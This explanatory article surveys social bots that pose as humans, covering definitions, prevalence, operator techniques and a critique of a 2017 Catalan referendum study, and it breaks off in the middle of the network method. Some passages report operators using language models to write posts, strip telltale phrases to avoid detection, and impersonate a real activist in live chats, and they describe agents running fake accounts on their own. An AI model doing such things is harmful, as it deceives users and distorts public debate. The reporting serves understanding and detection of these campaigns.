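# Social bots that pose as humans: whom they target, what they promote, and how hashtag networks reveal it

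## What a social bot is and what an investigation must show

A social bot is a social media account that presents itself as a person but is run wholly or mostly by software. It has a name and usually a picture and a history of posts. Operators use such accounts to sell things, make a politician look popular, flood a hashtag with irrelevant posts or smear an opponent. Most research on social bots concerns Twitter, which opened in 2006, became X in 2023, and for years let outside programs post through an open interface. In *Unpacking the Social Media Bot*, Gorwa and Guilbeault (2018) date one of the first political cases to 2010, when a small network of automated accounts attacked a candidate in a special election in Massachusetts. A year later, bots flooded the hashtags that Russian activists were using to discuss a presidential election.

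Since then, it has become common to blame bots for manipulating the debate when an election or quarrel has an unwelcome outcome. This may sometimes be true, but it is also a convenient accusation. Gorwa and Guilbeault point out that some governments have started calling dissidents bots. Anyone making or checking the accusation needs a definition that classifies accounts consistently and a clear idea of how many separate claims it involves.

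### Posts, links and networks

On Twitter (now X), users publish short posts and follow other users to receive theirs. A retweet (now called a "repost") shares someone else's post with one's own followers. A reply answers a post and appears beneath it. A mention includes another account's name, preceded by an @ sign, and the platform normally notifies that account. A hashtag is a word or several words run together after a # sign, and it links to other posts with the same tag. The trending list shows hashtags and phrases that are drawing unusual attention. Software compiles the list from users' activity, so someone who generates activity artificially may be able to get a hashtag or phrase onto it.

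Researchers turn these actions into a network, which is a set of points with links between some of them. In an interaction network, the points are accounts, and a link means that one account retweeted, replied to or mentioned another. The degree of a point is the number of its links. If Ben, Carla and Dani each retweet Ana, and Ben also replies to Carla, the network has four links, and the degrees are 3 for Ana, 2 for Ben, 2 for Carla and 1 for Dani. If direction matters, researchers count only incoming interactions, which gives three for Ana, one for Carla and none for Ben or Dani. Ana is the hub, the account that receives far more interactions than most.

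Now let someone set up twenty automated accounts that retweet Ana once each. Her degree jumps from 3 to 23 and she looks like the centre of a lively conversation, though not one more human being has taken an interest in her. (The points of a network can also be hashtags, with a link wherever two of them appear in the same post.)

### Which accounts count

Researchers disagree on how to define a social bot. *The Rise of Social Bots* (Ferrara, Varol and colleagues, 2014) defines it as an algorithm that "automatically produces content and interacts with humans on social media", and that tries to emulate people and perhaps to alter their behaviour. *Demystifying Misconceptions in Social Bots Research* (Cresci, Yang and colleagues, 2023) requires only total or partial automation. *What is a Social Media Bot?* (Ng and Carley, 2025) collects 18 academic definitions from 2016 to 2024, of which only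 five mention imitating or impersonating people. Its own definition covers any automated account that makes, spreads or collects content, or forms and breaks relationships, whether or not it imitates people or has malicious aims.

The public complaint about bots is about deception, so a definition that requires them to pose as humans fits it better than one that also covers automated accounts such as those posting earthquake alerts. The wider definition is still reasonable, because researchers can try to measure automation without judging what readers will think. But some of the "bots" reported in studies that use it never posed as humans.

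Several other kinds of account turn up in the same investigations.

| Account | Who or what produces the activity | What it shows to other users |
|---|---|---|
| Social bot | Software, wholly or largely | A person |
| Openly labelled bot | Software | A bot |
| Cyborg | Software and a person by turns | Usually a person |
| Sockpuppet | A person, by hand | A different, invented person |
| Paid troll | A person, for wages, often through several sockpuppets | An ordinary citizen with opinions |
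| Bought follower | Software or a cheap worker; it may never post | Someone who admires the buyer |

Openly labelled bots rarely alarm anybody. Sun, Gaskin and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the Reddit Bot Ecosystem*, studied 3,389 accounts that users of the discussion site Reddit had identified as bots, and sorted them into 18 types, several of which moderate discussions or do useful chores. AutoModerator, Reddit's official moderation bot, has posted more than 600 million comments since 2015. An account needed ten user votes to enter the sample, and covert bots may well disappear before they collect that many, so the study mostly covers long-lived and helpful bots.

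Gorwa and Guilbeault would use "social bot" only for automated accounts and "sockpuppet" for accounts that a person operates by hand. The Internet Research Agency near St Petersburg, the best-known employer of paid trolls, allegedly housed hundreds of writers who posted under fake profiles. Journalists called these accounts "Russian bots" or "Russian trolls" more or less at random, and Polish speakers use the two words almost interchangeably. Bought followers are a different kind of category because they are defined by their sale. Some are social bots, and low-paid workers operate the others.

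Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, acts against coordinated inauthentic behaviour. It defines this as a coordinated effort to manipulate public debate for a strategic goal, in which fake accounts are central. The definition does not depend on whether software controls the accounts, so it also covers campaigns in which people run all the fake accounts by hand.

Partly automated accounts are hard to classify. Suppose a town councillor writes ten posts on Sunday evening and uses a scheduling tool to release them through the week. Gorwa and Guilbeault ask whether such a user is already a cyborg, a "bot-assisted human or human-assisted bot", and note that nobody has settled how much automation that takes. Under the narrower definition, the councillor is fairly clearly a person, having chosen the words and signed them with a real name, while the software only posted them. Under Cresci and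 colleagues' wording, though, the account is partially automated and could count as a bot. Either classification is defensible if it is applied consistently. Cresci and colleagues warn that an evaluator who labels cyborgs as people will count false alarms against a detector built on the wider definition, even though it worked as intended.

Next, suppose the councillor has a language model, the kind of software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write every reply. If the councillor reads each draft and decides whether to send it, the model is a ghostwriter. If the model picks the posts to answer and its replies go out unread, the account is run by a language-model agent, meaning software that uses a language model to decide what an account posts and does, with little human prompting. Once such replies make up most of the account's activity, the account is a social bot, even though the councillor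 is a real person.

X seems to make about the same distinction. The News International's *X removes 42,000 AI chatbot accounts, wins praise from users* (2026) quotes the company's head of product, Nikita Bier, who objected in July 2026 to using AI to engage with users "without a human in the loop". In October X added a test of whether people run suspect profiles, as Hutchinson reported in *X adds liveness check to counter bots* (2026). The councillor would presumably pass this test, since finding a person behind an account does not establish who wrote its replies.

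### Six claims in one sentence

"Bots manipulated this debate" packs together at least six claims:

1. Software ran the accounts.
2. The accounts posed as people.
3. They acted together.
4. They addressed particular users.
5. Those users saw the posts.
6. The posts changed what those users thought or did.

Outsiders judge whether an account is automated from its behaviour: how often it posts, at what hours, and how much it repeats itself. Platforms can judge better because they also hold sign-in details and network addresses, which academics do not get. Even excellent evidence of automation doesn't show that an account poses as human, since a feed of public-health notices is as automated as a fake nurse from Ohio. The evidence for that is the persona, the account's invented identity: a name that belongs to nobody, a stolen or generated photograph, a made-up biography, and no label disclosing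 the automation. Some automated accounts carry a real person's identity. Gorwa and Guilbeault report that some users volunteered their real profiles for automated political posting during the 2017 British general election.

Social bots don't necessarily work together. A hundred hobbyists may each run one for their own reasons. To show that accounts were coordinated, an investigator needs to find similarities in behaviour that independent users would be unlikely to produce by chance, such as repeatedly posting identical text within the same few seconds. The comparison with independent users matters because thousands of them may also post the same word at once, for example after a goal in a cup final.

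Even coordinated accounts may simply have broadcast to whoever was there, so an investigation must show separately that they targeted anyone. Replies and mentions are addressed to particular users, so investigators can count how many each user received. But popular accounts receive more from everyone, so evidence of targeting must show that the bots singled out some users more than ordinary accounts did. Massimo Stella and colleagues' 2018 study of the Catalan independence referendum, which combined bot detection with hashtag analysis, mainly addresses this step.

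A user can be the target of a post and never see it. In late August 2026, X announced that it had found a Chinese bot farm of roughly 200,000 accounts, some of them attacking American data centres. Stan (2026) reports in *X's Chinese data centre bots had almost no audience* that a researcher traced 59 of those accounts and found no engagement with them. Proving exposure requires records of what the platform displayed to whom. Even view counts need careful interpretation. After the 2016 US election, researchers concluded that posts from apparently Russian-linked Facebook pages had received more than 100 million views. According to Gorwa and Guilbeault, others replied that automated accounts could have generated some of those views, and that outsiders could not tell how many came from real Americans.

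The last claim is the one people care about, and it has the least research behind it. A user who saw a bot's post and then voted the bot's way may have already planned to. Testing the claim requires a comparison with similar users who did not see the post, ideally where chance determined who saw it. Cresci and colleagues find that the field has concentrated on detecting bots and describing their behaviour, leaving their impact largely unexplored. *Human-machine social systems* (Tsvetkova, Yasseri and colleagues, 2024) adds that the mere suspicion that machines are present can change how people act. Bots that hardly anyone saw could therefore harm a debate if enough people had heard about them.

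The accusation is hard to establish because all six of its claims must be true. Suppose someone is 80 per cent sure of the first claim, and 80 per cent sure of each later claim if the earlier ones are true. The probability that all six are true is then 0.8⁶, or about 0.26, so the accusation is more likely false than true even though each claim has good evidence.

Showing that the accounts were not automated does not rule out manipulation of the debate. Cresci and colleagues list other agents who spread falsehoods, including state-sponsored trolls, users who collude for malicious ends, and people who pass things on without knowing what they are part of.

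### How common social bots are

Readers will probably first meet the estimate that 9 to 15 per cent of Twitter users are bots. It dates from 2017, and *A Comparative Analysis of Transformer Models in Social Bot Detection* (2025) still cites it, with the date. According to *Where Has the Foreign Signal Gone?* (2026), Twitter's own disclosures put false or spam accounts below 5 per cent of its "monetizable daily active users", roughly the accounts that log in on a given day and can receive advertisements. Elon Musk, who later bought the company, said in 2022 that the share was at least 20 per cent. These figures do not necessarily conflict, because Twitter was counting false and spam accounts, and a bot can be neither, such as one that openly posts weather reports.

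Newer academic figures cover particular conversations rather than the whole platform. Ng and Carley (2025) ran one detector, BotHunter, on some 200 million users in seven Twitter datasets, which covered topics such as elections, the coronavirus and two superhero films. Bots made up about 20 per cent of users on average, and 43 per cent in the dataset on the 2020 US election. Although the paper is from 2025, the tweets date from roughly 2018 to 2021. In *The Foundations of Cyber Social Agents*, Ng (2026) also reports that bots averaged about 20 per cent of the accounts affiliated with each country.

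*Where Has the Foreign Signal Gone?* uses a labelled sample in which bots also happen to make up 43 per cent of accounts, though such a sample need not mirror the platform. Those bots wrote 52 per cent of the posts, so their share of activity was larger than their share of accounts. The gap can be very wide. Pew Research Center (2018) found that suspected bots had posted 66 per cent of the tweeted links to popular news and current-event sites, and that the 500 busiest of them had posted 22 per cent of all such links. Bots could post that share of links and still be a small minority of users.

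The current figures for Facebook come from its owner, Meta (2026), which estimates that fake accounts made up about 4 per cent of Facebook's daily active people in the third quarter of 2025 and 5 per cent in the fourth. Meta also reports acting against 692 million and 1.1 billion fake accounts in those two quarters, but these counts don't show how many fakes are in circulation, since Meta catches many within minutes of their creation. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* also counts personal profiles opened for a business or a pet as fake, so a fake account is not necessarily automated. Social Media Today adds that many people doubt the 4 per cent figure because of the fake profiles they encounter.

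Writers on social bots sometimes open with a statistic that doesn't measure them, an estimate by security and hosting firms that bots produce more than half of all web traffic. Gorwa and Guilbeault found that the "bots" in this estimate are crawlers and similar programs, which index web pages for search engines and never interact with people.

Cresci and colleagues regard the true number of social bots as unknown, and it became harder to find out in 2023, when X ended free data access for researchers. Detectors also make mistakes. In *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies*, Gallwitz and Kreil (2022) argue that one popular detector makes so many mistakes that studies based on it have investigated only its false alarms. Ng and Carley still suggest 20 per cent as a baseline, above which an analyst would have reason to look closer at a debate. But Ng notes that studies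 using the same detector have counted accounts as bots at thresholds from 0.5 to 0.8, and the choice of threshold changes the share of bots they find. An analyst who finds 30 per cent bots in one debate therefore needs to compare it with another debate, using the same detector and threshold, before the number means much.

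## How automated accounts pass for people

Someone who sees an unfamiliar account can check its picture and biography, when it joined, when it posts, what it shares, how it writes, and how it responds to replies. An operator who wants the account to pass for a person has to get all of these roughly right. Ten years ago, a script (a program that follows fixed rules) could handle the first few. Writing and conversation were the hard part, and language models have changed those two the most.

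Much of what outsiders know about current methods comes from two company reports. Meta's *Adversarial Threat Report* (August 2026) covers networks of fake accounts that Meta removed from Facebook and Instagram. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers people who used its Claude models to prepare such campaigns, among other abuses. Meta can see accounts and sign-ins, while Anthropic can see what an operator asks a model to write but not what the operator then does with the text elsewhere. Both companies can describe only the operations they caught, so the reports leave out the best-hidden ones.

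### The profile

In 2014, Ferrara and colleagues were already describing bots that searched the web for pictures and facts to fill their profiles, and others that copied a real user's name with a letter or two changed. An image search may turn up the owner of a stolen photograph, a risk that bots can avoid by using a generated face.

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department Leads Efforts Among Federal, International, and Private Sector Partners* (2024) describes an early case on a larger scale. Staff of the Russian state broadcaster RT developed a bot farm, which Russia's security service operated. Its profiles were invented with the help of AI, and many were presented as belonging to Americans. American investigators searched 968 of the bot farm's accounts on X.

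Two years later, Meta found generative AI in every coordinated inauthentic network it described in its report. Meta said that a year earlier, only the best-funded operators had used AI to produce content, and only occasionally. But the finding covers networks with a few generated profile photos as well as those that produce text, pictures and video automatically.

A Russian network aimed mainly at France shows how elaborate fake personas can now be. Its operators invented an Israeli think tank, the International Burke Institute, and a staff of analysts, investigative journalists and former government employees. They used AI to generate a photograph of each person, videos of the same face talking to the camera, and supporting biographies, research articles and graphics. Meta calls these "full-stack synthetic personas", borrowing a programming term for building every layer of a piece of software.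 Readers who doubted a photograph could watch the person speak or look up the institute's website. OpenAI, which tipped Meta off, found that the website held copied and misattributed academic work.

Despite all this and some $6,400 spent on advertisements, the network gained only about 200 followers on Facebook and another 200 on Instagram. A detailed persona may hold up when people examine it, but it doesn't ensure that anyone will take an interest. An Iranian network with less elaborate inventions attracted about 79,400 followers on Instagram, though some of those may also have been fake. Its 35 accounts posed as activists, students and graphic designers in cities such as Washington, San Diego and Atlanta, and connected through American and Canadian internet addresses. The operators ran political meme accounts and tagged real journalists and politicians to propose joint posts.

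Fake experts are still popular. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (October 2026) describes a Russian and an Iranian campaign that used false-front journalists and a think tank.

### Age and history

A new account that posts strong opinions about a foreign election looks suspicious. A language model can write ten years' worth of posts in a few minutes, but operators can't backdate them because the platform dates each post. They must either wait for their accounts to age or get older accounts from someone else.

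Some automated accounts don't try to pass for people. Anthropic traced about 70 fake news websites to a French advertising agency, which promoted them with 70 matching accounts on X and more than 250 commenting accounts. Most of these accounts were created in June and July 2025, about when the websites appeared, and investigators could use the timing to link them.

Other operators prepare accounts in advance. Meta removed about 575,000 accounts that someone had mass-produced in Pakistan and mostly left dormant. Meta thinks they were probably being stored until someone needed accounts old enough to look credible. It reported the case under fraud rather than political manipulation. In another network, Russian operators who targeted Hungary created some Facebook Pages (public profiles for organisations) months in advance and posted ordinary news there, then renamed them all at the same time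 just before the campaign. Anthropic describes a platform that aged its fake accounts automatically, with a "warm-up" period before use. An Istanbul company sold the platform, which was aimed mainly at Malaysia.

Two Six Technologies, a contractor that tracks Russian and Chinese influence accounts on X, found between 5,000 and 11,000 active accounts for each country throughout 2024, 2025 and 2026. Operators were reusing old accounts for new campaigns, and few had started using AI agents to open new ones. The company suggests that operators may lack the skill, or that X may be good enough at stopping them.

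### The daily rhythm

A crude script posts every fifteen minutes, day and night, while people sleep, go to work, and post in bursts when something happens. Programmers made bots imitate human timing long before language models. Ferrara and colleagues described bots that copied the daily cycle of human activity and its sudden spikes. A bot needs only a schedule to keep believable hours, not an understanding of language, so for at least a decade the timing of a single account's posts has been weak evidence that a person runs it.

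It is harder to keep many accounts from acting in unison. On 11 September 2025 the French agency's websites published nearly identical articles about the conflict between Rwanda and the Democratic Republic of Congo within three minutes of each other, which is how Anthropic first noticed signs of coordination. Meta describes a network run from Ukraine and Bulgaria in which one cluster of accounts posted the same text in very quick succession. The network's operators used language models to write original articles for their news sites, but still distributed them the way a botnet would have in 2014.

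Two Six Technologies found that the Russian and Chinese accounts it tracks cut their posting by half between 2024 and 2026. Their operators could be trying harder to resemble ordinary users, few of whom post fifty times a day. The drop could also be due to smaller budgets or better removal by X.

### What the account shares

A bot that only retweets a list of politicians is soon easy to spot, because real people have interests besides one referendum. Finding other material for a bot used to take work, and the easy solution was to repost real users. Fortune (2024) describes how accounts in Spamouflage, a long-running Chinese influence network, posed as Americans while posting little of their own. Their apparent tastes were convincing because they reposted real partisans, with some accounts sharing far-right posts to appeal to Republicans and others sharing far-left posts to appeal to Democrats.

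Operators of fake accounts were still borrowing genuine content in 2026. Meta found that a Russian state-linked organisation, ANO Dialog, repeatedly promoted real news articles that suited its aims, which made its fake accounts look like those of people who read newspapers. Another network, aimed at France and several African countries, first ran patriotic advertisements with no political content to gather a real audience, then started putting politics into those people's feeds.

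An account run by a language-model agent could read what each audience posts and choose its material accordingly. Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025) reports on internal documents from GoLaxy, a Chinese company, leaked to researchers at Vanderbilt University. According to the researchers, the company appeared to use AI to mine social media profiles and produce content that "feels authentic, adapts in real-time and avoids detection". The documents seem to concern operations in Taiwan and Hong Kong. Because they are the company's description of its own product, they are good evidence of what it was trying to build but much weaker evidence of how well the product worked.

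### Language

An operator of scripted accounts wrote one message, or a template with a few interchangeable words, and posted it from hundreds of accounts. Anyone who searched for the wording of one post found the others. Foreign operators also made language mistakes that gave them away to native speakers.

A language model removes most of the work of writing varied posts. Anthropic found an operator in Kenya who used Claude to write political posts in batches of exactly 50 and instructed it to make them look like spontaneous comments from ordinary citizens. A large share praised the energy minister for stopping a rise in electricity prices. The operator used the same procedure, word for word, to advertise retail brands. Meta found a commercial network in Israel that automated comments to fit the posts they appeared under.

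The language mistakes that give away foreign operators are disappearing too. Anthropic describes an operator aligned with the Chinese government who spoke no Arabic and tried to recruit informants in Syria. Claude drafted the messages in the regional dialect and translated incoming replies. The operator also had it play an Arabic-speaking expert who checked the messages for dialect and military vocabulary. A human ran this operation, but recipients could no longer have told from the grammar that the operator was foreign.

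Language models have recognizable writing habits, so several of the bot operators Anthropic caught kept lists of banned words or told the model to remove signs of automated text. Researchers discovered one botnet, fox8, because its accounts had accidentally posted a language model's telltale phrases.

### Conversation

A scripted bot could answer a message that contained a word it was set to recognise, but it usually could not answer the next question. An operator had to type the replies in any real conversation, so the number of conversations depended on the number of staff. A language model can answer almost anything, in character and at any hour.

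In one operation that Anthropic disrupted, the operators cloned a real activist's personal Telegram account and told Claude, in Persian, that it was now the activist. Claude read roughly 8,400 of his Telegram posts to copy his style, then held live political conversations with his contacts, some of them inside Iran. As far as Anthropic knows, the contacts did not realise they were writing to an AI-assisted account. The operators analysed 51,944 archived messages from these conversations and drew up psychological profiles of dozens of people in Iran. They also sent an invented news headline to more than 30 of the contacts at once.

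Anthropic connects the operation to the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran, an exiled opposition group usually known as the MEK. At least four of the people involved worked for media outlets of the group's political wing, though Anthropic could not establish how much of the operation the leadership directed. Anthropic also does not say what the contacts thought of the messages.

An operator who impersonates somebody's friend can skip most of the work described so far. The activist had already spent years building up a history, interests and trust. But the operator has to convince people who know how the activist writes.

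### Accounts that agents run from start to finish

In most of these cases people directed the work and used a model for parts of it. The Jerusalem Post's *NYT: State-backed, private groups used AI agents to manipulate online discourse* (2026) summarises a September 2026 New York Times investigation into campaigns in which agents seem to have done nearly everything. US officials and cybersecurity experts traced the campaigns to state-backed groups in China and Iran and to two private Israeli firms. The groups built agents on open Chinese models, which anyone can download and modify. Without constant prompting, the agents opened fake accounts on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok, then filled the profiles with false material about politics and current events. Officials told the Times that this was one of the first times agents built on Chinese models had handled every stage of a campaign.

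Former employees of the spyware maker NSO Group founded one of the Israeli firms, IntelEye, in Tel Aviv. According to the investigation, IntelEye ran roughly 1,000 AI-powered accounts to manipulate discussion of the coming Israeli elections. The accounts used a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek and posted both for and against Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu.

IntelEye's co-founder, Maor Sellek, told the Times that the company "does not operate influence campaigns" and that this was defensive research into how people could misuse poorly safeguarded models. He said that IntelEye had bought 10,000 accounts and handed them to autonomous agents, that only about 1,000 of the accounts worked, and that the agents' comments had not raised engagement much.

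The two sides largely agree on what the accounts did. Posting on both sides of an election fits a technical test, but it would also fit an operator who wanted to inflame an argument or who had several clients. Users had no way to know that the accounts they met might be part of an experiment. The company's motive makes no difference to whether bots were present in the debate, but it matters a good deal to the further accusation that someone set out to sway the election.

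A month earlier, Meta had written that it had not yet seen threat actors use agents "extensively at scale". The Times's findings don't really contradict this. A thousand working accounts is a real operation, but a very small one compared with the stock of accounts Meta removed in Pakistan.

### The argument about AI swarms

Agents could also cooperate, which some researchers think would be worse than having many of them. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues make this case in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, published in *Science* in January 2026. They define a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that keep lasting identities and memories, pursue shared goals while varying their tone and content, adapt in real time, need little human oversight, and can work across platforms.

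An ordinary botnet floods a hashtag and gets banned. They argue that an agent able to remember its earlier conversations could instead stay in a community for months, pick up its slang and become a regular long before its operator wanted anything promoted. Many such agents could then push the same story in different words and at different hours. Detectors of coordinated accounts mostly look for behaviour too similar to be chance, so this variety would help the agents escape detection.

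The swarm would next place its story in several communities that rarely talk to each other. Someone who hears it from left-wing students and again from retired soldiers will reasonably assume it has wide support. Schroeder and colleagues call this synthetic consensus, and they expect it to work because people adjust their opinions to what their peers seem to think, often more than to the evidence.

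Following a crowd can make sense if its members think for themselves. If 21 people answer a yes-or-no question independently, each with a 60 per cent chance of being right, the majority will be right about 83 per cent of the time, more often than any one of them. If a single operator writes all 21 answers, the majority is right only as often as the operator, who may be lying. A reader who cannot tell the two crowds apart will give the second far too much weight, and may make it look larger by repeating its claims.

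Schroeder and colleagues say these harms depend on platforms whose ranking rewards coordinated messages and on users who stay on those platforms. The harms could weaken if users moved to smaller groups or to trusted news outlets. Some operators might welcome having their bots exposed, because people who think that bots are everywhere stop trusting real users too.

By late 2026 published cases had matched parts of the definition.

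| Part of the definition | Closest published case | What remains a forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Lasting identity and memory | Anthropic found an agent platform with long-term memory files behind the Telegram operation | Agents that spend months becoming trusted members of a community |
| Shared goals, varied content | The French agency's websites rewrote the same story in opposite political directions | Thousands of personas that divide the work among themselves |
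| Adaptation in real time | Claude answered the activist's contacts live | Agents that test millions of small variations and spread the winners |
| Little human oversight | The Jerusalem Post describes agents that handled every stage of a campaign | Groups of agents that develop norms of their own |
| Several platforms | The same agents opened accounts on four platforms | Very little, since campaigns run by people already do this |

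None of these cases clearly had all five properties. The Telegram operation, for instance, had memory and live conversation, but a committee of people approved its output. No one has documented a synthetic consensus that formed across separate communities and changed their members' beliefs. Anthropic found that most of the content it uncovered drew little or no genuine engagement, and that the widest real reach came through state broadcasters. In *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, DiResta (2026) accepts that generative AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign influence campaigns, but treats their effect on public opinion as an open question.

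The evidence so far points weakly against the forecast that swarms will escape detection. Meta says that it identified its 2026 networks through behaviour, technical traces and network analysis, and that AI-written content did not hide these. Its report shows that many operators who use AI still get caught, but it cannot show what share of them do, because a swarm that had escaped detection would not appear in it.

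### Whether people can tell

Bots may not need all this effort to pass for people, because users often fail to recognise them. *Human Perception of LLM-generated Text Content in Social Media Environments* (Radivojevic, Chou and colleagues, 2024) reports a test of 1,095 people, nearly all born in the United States. Each read two discussion threads, with an opening post and five replies apiece, and ticked every reply that seemed to come from a bot. They correctly identified whether a post came from a bot or a person 42 per cent of the time, while guessing at random would have given 50 per cent. The threads came from an earlier experiment in which 36 people talked live with 30 bots and were also right 42 per cent of the time.

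Scores below chance are surprising, but the set-up may partly explain them. In the live experiment, the researchers assigned the 36 people personas written in the same manner as the bots' instructions, so some of the humans may have sounded like machines. In the larger survey, a reply that the reader left unticked presumably counted as human, which would lower the scores of readers who marked few replies as bots. The bots ran on GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2, all from 2023 and far behind current models.

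Programs can often pass for people in conversation. In a Turing test, a judge exchanges messages with one or two hidden partners and tries to tell person from program. *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) summarises the best-known recent tests. Jones and Bergen had judges talk to a person and a program at the same time and choose the human. When GPT-4.5 was instructed to play a persona, judges chose it over the real person in 73 per cent of games. The result depended heavily on those instructions. Jannai and colleagues had more than 1.5 million players chat for two minutes with either a person or a bot. Players identified their partner correctly in 68 per cent of all games and in 60 per cent of those against a bot, where guessing would give 50 per cent.

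Passing as human seems to be harder for AI models in groups, at least for the models researchers have tested. In *The Collective Turing Test* (2025), people trying to tell real online discussions from ones written entirely by a model were right 61 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. They were less accurate with Llama 3 than with GPT-4o, and short discussions seemed harder to judge than long ones. In *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026), people and AI agents chatted in small live groups. The people usually identified the agents, though a fair number of agents passed. The people also made more spelling mistakes than the agents. But the study was small, and its models included Qwen2.5-14B and gpt-oss-20b, which are much weaker than the models a well-funded operator could use.

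Two studies resemble the Telegram case in that a model imitated a particular person. Wellyanto and colleagues built a system from ten years of one author's private messages and tested it on 20 of the author's friends and colleagues. When the judges had to choose between the system and a friend who was also imitating the author, they took the system for the author in 7 of 10 rounds. When they had to choose between the system and the author, they correctly picked the author in 13 of 20. Random guessing would produce results at least this lopsided about one time in three in the first comparison and one in four in the second, so neither result is strong evidence.

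In *Individual Turing Test* (2026), five strangers and seven acquaintances of a man judged his real replies against imitations. The strangers found some of the imitations more plausible, while the acquaintances chose the real replies most often. Twelve judges are very few, but the difference makes sense, because acquaintances can judge whether a message sounds like him and not only whether it sounds human.

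The activist's contacts had that advantage, and apparently it didn't help them. They also had no reason to look for an impostor and no genuine message to compare with the fake one. The judges in these experiments knew that they were looking for a machine or an impersonator. People scrolling through a feed get no such warning, so they probably do worse. However, someone who becomes suspicious of an account on a real platform can check its age, history and other posts, which most of the experiments withheld.

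Investigators, like everyone else, have trouble spotting bots by eye. Radivojevic and colleagues cite Kolomeets and colleagues, who argue that people label bots too inconsistently for their labels to serve as a standard, and that a detector trained on those labels learns the same mistakes.

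## A worked case: the Catalan referendum on Twitter, 2017

On 1 October 2017 the government of Catalonia, a region in north-eastern Spain, held a referendum on independence. Spain's Constitutional Court had ruled in September that such a vote was unconstitutional, and courts had ordered the police to prevent it. Shortly after 9 a.m., national police with batons charged people who had linked arms outside a polling station in Girona (Human Rights Watch, 2017). Footage of similar scenes elsewhere spread on social media, and by the next day 893 people had reported injuries.

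Stella, Ferrara and De Domenico examined how people and bots discussed the referendum on Twitter in *Bots increase exposure to negative and inflammatory content in online social systems*, published in PNAS in 2018. They concluded that bots at the edge of the network targeted influential people on both sides while "bombarding Independentists with violent contents". Later researchers have cited the article as evidence that bots inflame political conflict. Most of its counts look sound, but they don't fully support several of its conclusions.

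### Collecting the posts

Stella and colleagues searched for seven terms: #Catalunya, #Catalonia, #Catalogna (the region's Italian name), #1Oct, #votarem (Catalan for "we will vote"), #referendum and #1O (short for the date of the vote). They collected posts from 22 September to 3 October through Twitter's search interface, which returned nearly every matching post. The streaming interface might have returned only a sample.

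The choice of terms affects whose posts are collected. The list included #votarem, a slogan used by supporters of the vote, but no slogan used by opponents. The term #referendum also isn't specific to Catalonia. Iraqi Kurdistan held an independence referendum on 25 September, three days into the collection, and the article's methods section includes no step for removing posts about it.

It is also unclear how many users the study covered. The abstract gives nearly 4 million posts by almost 1 million users, while the methods section gives about 3.6 million posts by 523,000 users. Loose rounding could explain the difference in posts, but not the difference in users. The larger user count may include people whom others mentioned but who never used a search term. In the article's supplement, Stella and colleagues give a third figure, describing a search for bots among "over 2 million users,"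 and refer to MacronLeaks, the release of hacked campaign emails before the French election of May 2017. This passage seems to be left over from an earlier study of that election.

The figure in the methods section is the most believable. *Bots are less central than verified accounts during contentious political events* (González-Bailón and De Domenico, 2021) also studied the Catalan referendum, over a slightly longer collection period, and found about 630,000 users. The discrepancy has little effect on the later steps, which use a much smaller network, but it matters to anyone who wants to estimate the number of bots from a percentage of users.

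### Counting posts and replies

A classifier then labelled each account as human or bot using ten features of its profile data. On benchmark data, about 92 per cent of the accounts it labelled as bots were bots. In the Catalan data, it labelled nearly one in three users as bots, which would be about 170,000 of the 523,000 accounts.

According to Stella and colleagues, these accounts produced 23.6 per cent of all posts and 38.8 per cent of all replies. Their activity rose and fell over the day much as people's did, and both groups posted far more on the day of the vote. The percentages are slightly uncertain because they are described as shares of the total in the text and caption, but the graph's axis is labelled "Bots/Humans %". If they are ratios of bot to human activity, the bots' shares would be about 19 per cent of posts and 28 per cent of replies.

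The bots made up nearly a third of the accounts but produced less than a quarter of the posts, so the average bot posted about a third less than the average human. This doesn't fit the usual picture of a few bots posting far more than everyone else. Many of the bots may have been built to be inconspicuous, or the classifier may have mistaken a good number of people who posted little for bots.

Stella and colleagues take the high share of replies as a sign that bots preferred to address people directly. But bots mostly retweeted humans. Interactions from bots to humans made up 19 per cent of all interactions, and of these, 74 per cent were retweets and 25 per cent were mentions, which leaves about 1 per cent for replies. Both findings can be true, since replies may have been rare for everybody.

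Whether "bombarding" is the right word depends on the type of interaction. Replies and mentions can put violent content in front of someone, but a retweet only passes on that person's own words.

### Keeping only the strong ties

A network of every retweet, reply and mention would include many accidental contacts. Researchers often remove them by setting a minimum, such as three retweets, but a slightly different minimum can produce a very different network. Stella and colleagues instead drew a link from one account to another only if the first had retweeted the second and had also replied to it or mentioned it during the twelve days.

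If Ben retweets Ana on Monday and replies to her on Thursday, he gets a link to her. Dani retweets Ana fifty times but never writes to her, and Carla sends Ana ten insulting replies but retweets nothing, so neither of them gets a link to Ana.

Stella and colleagues call the result the core network. It had about 12,000 accounts and 16,000 links, and it does not record the order of events or how many times two accounts interacted. As a check, they ranked accounts by number of links received and by frequency of interactions, and the two rankings agreed closely (a correlation of 0.81).

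The rule is a sensible way to find people in the same camp, because people mostly retweet those they agree with, but it is less suitable for finding attacks. A bot that only sent abuse to its opponents would be in Carla's position and would not appear in the core. Every link from a bot to a human in this network includes at least one retweet, which normally counts as an endorsement. The rule also excludes the simplest amplifying bots, which only retweet.

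The core also contains only about 2 per cent of the 523,000 users. Bots make up roughly 15 per cent of the core, half their share of the whole discussion. The study's main findings about targeting therefore concern around 1,900 of the roughly 170,000 accounts labelled as bots.

### Splitting the network in two

To find the opposing camps, Stella and colleagues tried to divide the core into two groups with as few links as possible between them. Checking every division of 12,000 accounts would take far too long, so they approximated the best one using the Fiedler vector.

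It starts from a table called the Laplacian:

L = D − A

Here A is a table with a row and a column for every account. It has a 1 wherever two accounts are linked and a 0 everywhere else. D is a table of the same size, with each account's number of links on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The Fiedler vector is the eigenvector of L for its smallest non-zero eigenvalue. It gives each account i a number xᵢ, chosen so that linked accounts get similar numbers. These numbers minimize the sum of (xᵢ − xⱼ)² over all links, provided that they add up to zero and their squares add up to one. Without these conditions, giving every account the same number would minimize the sum.

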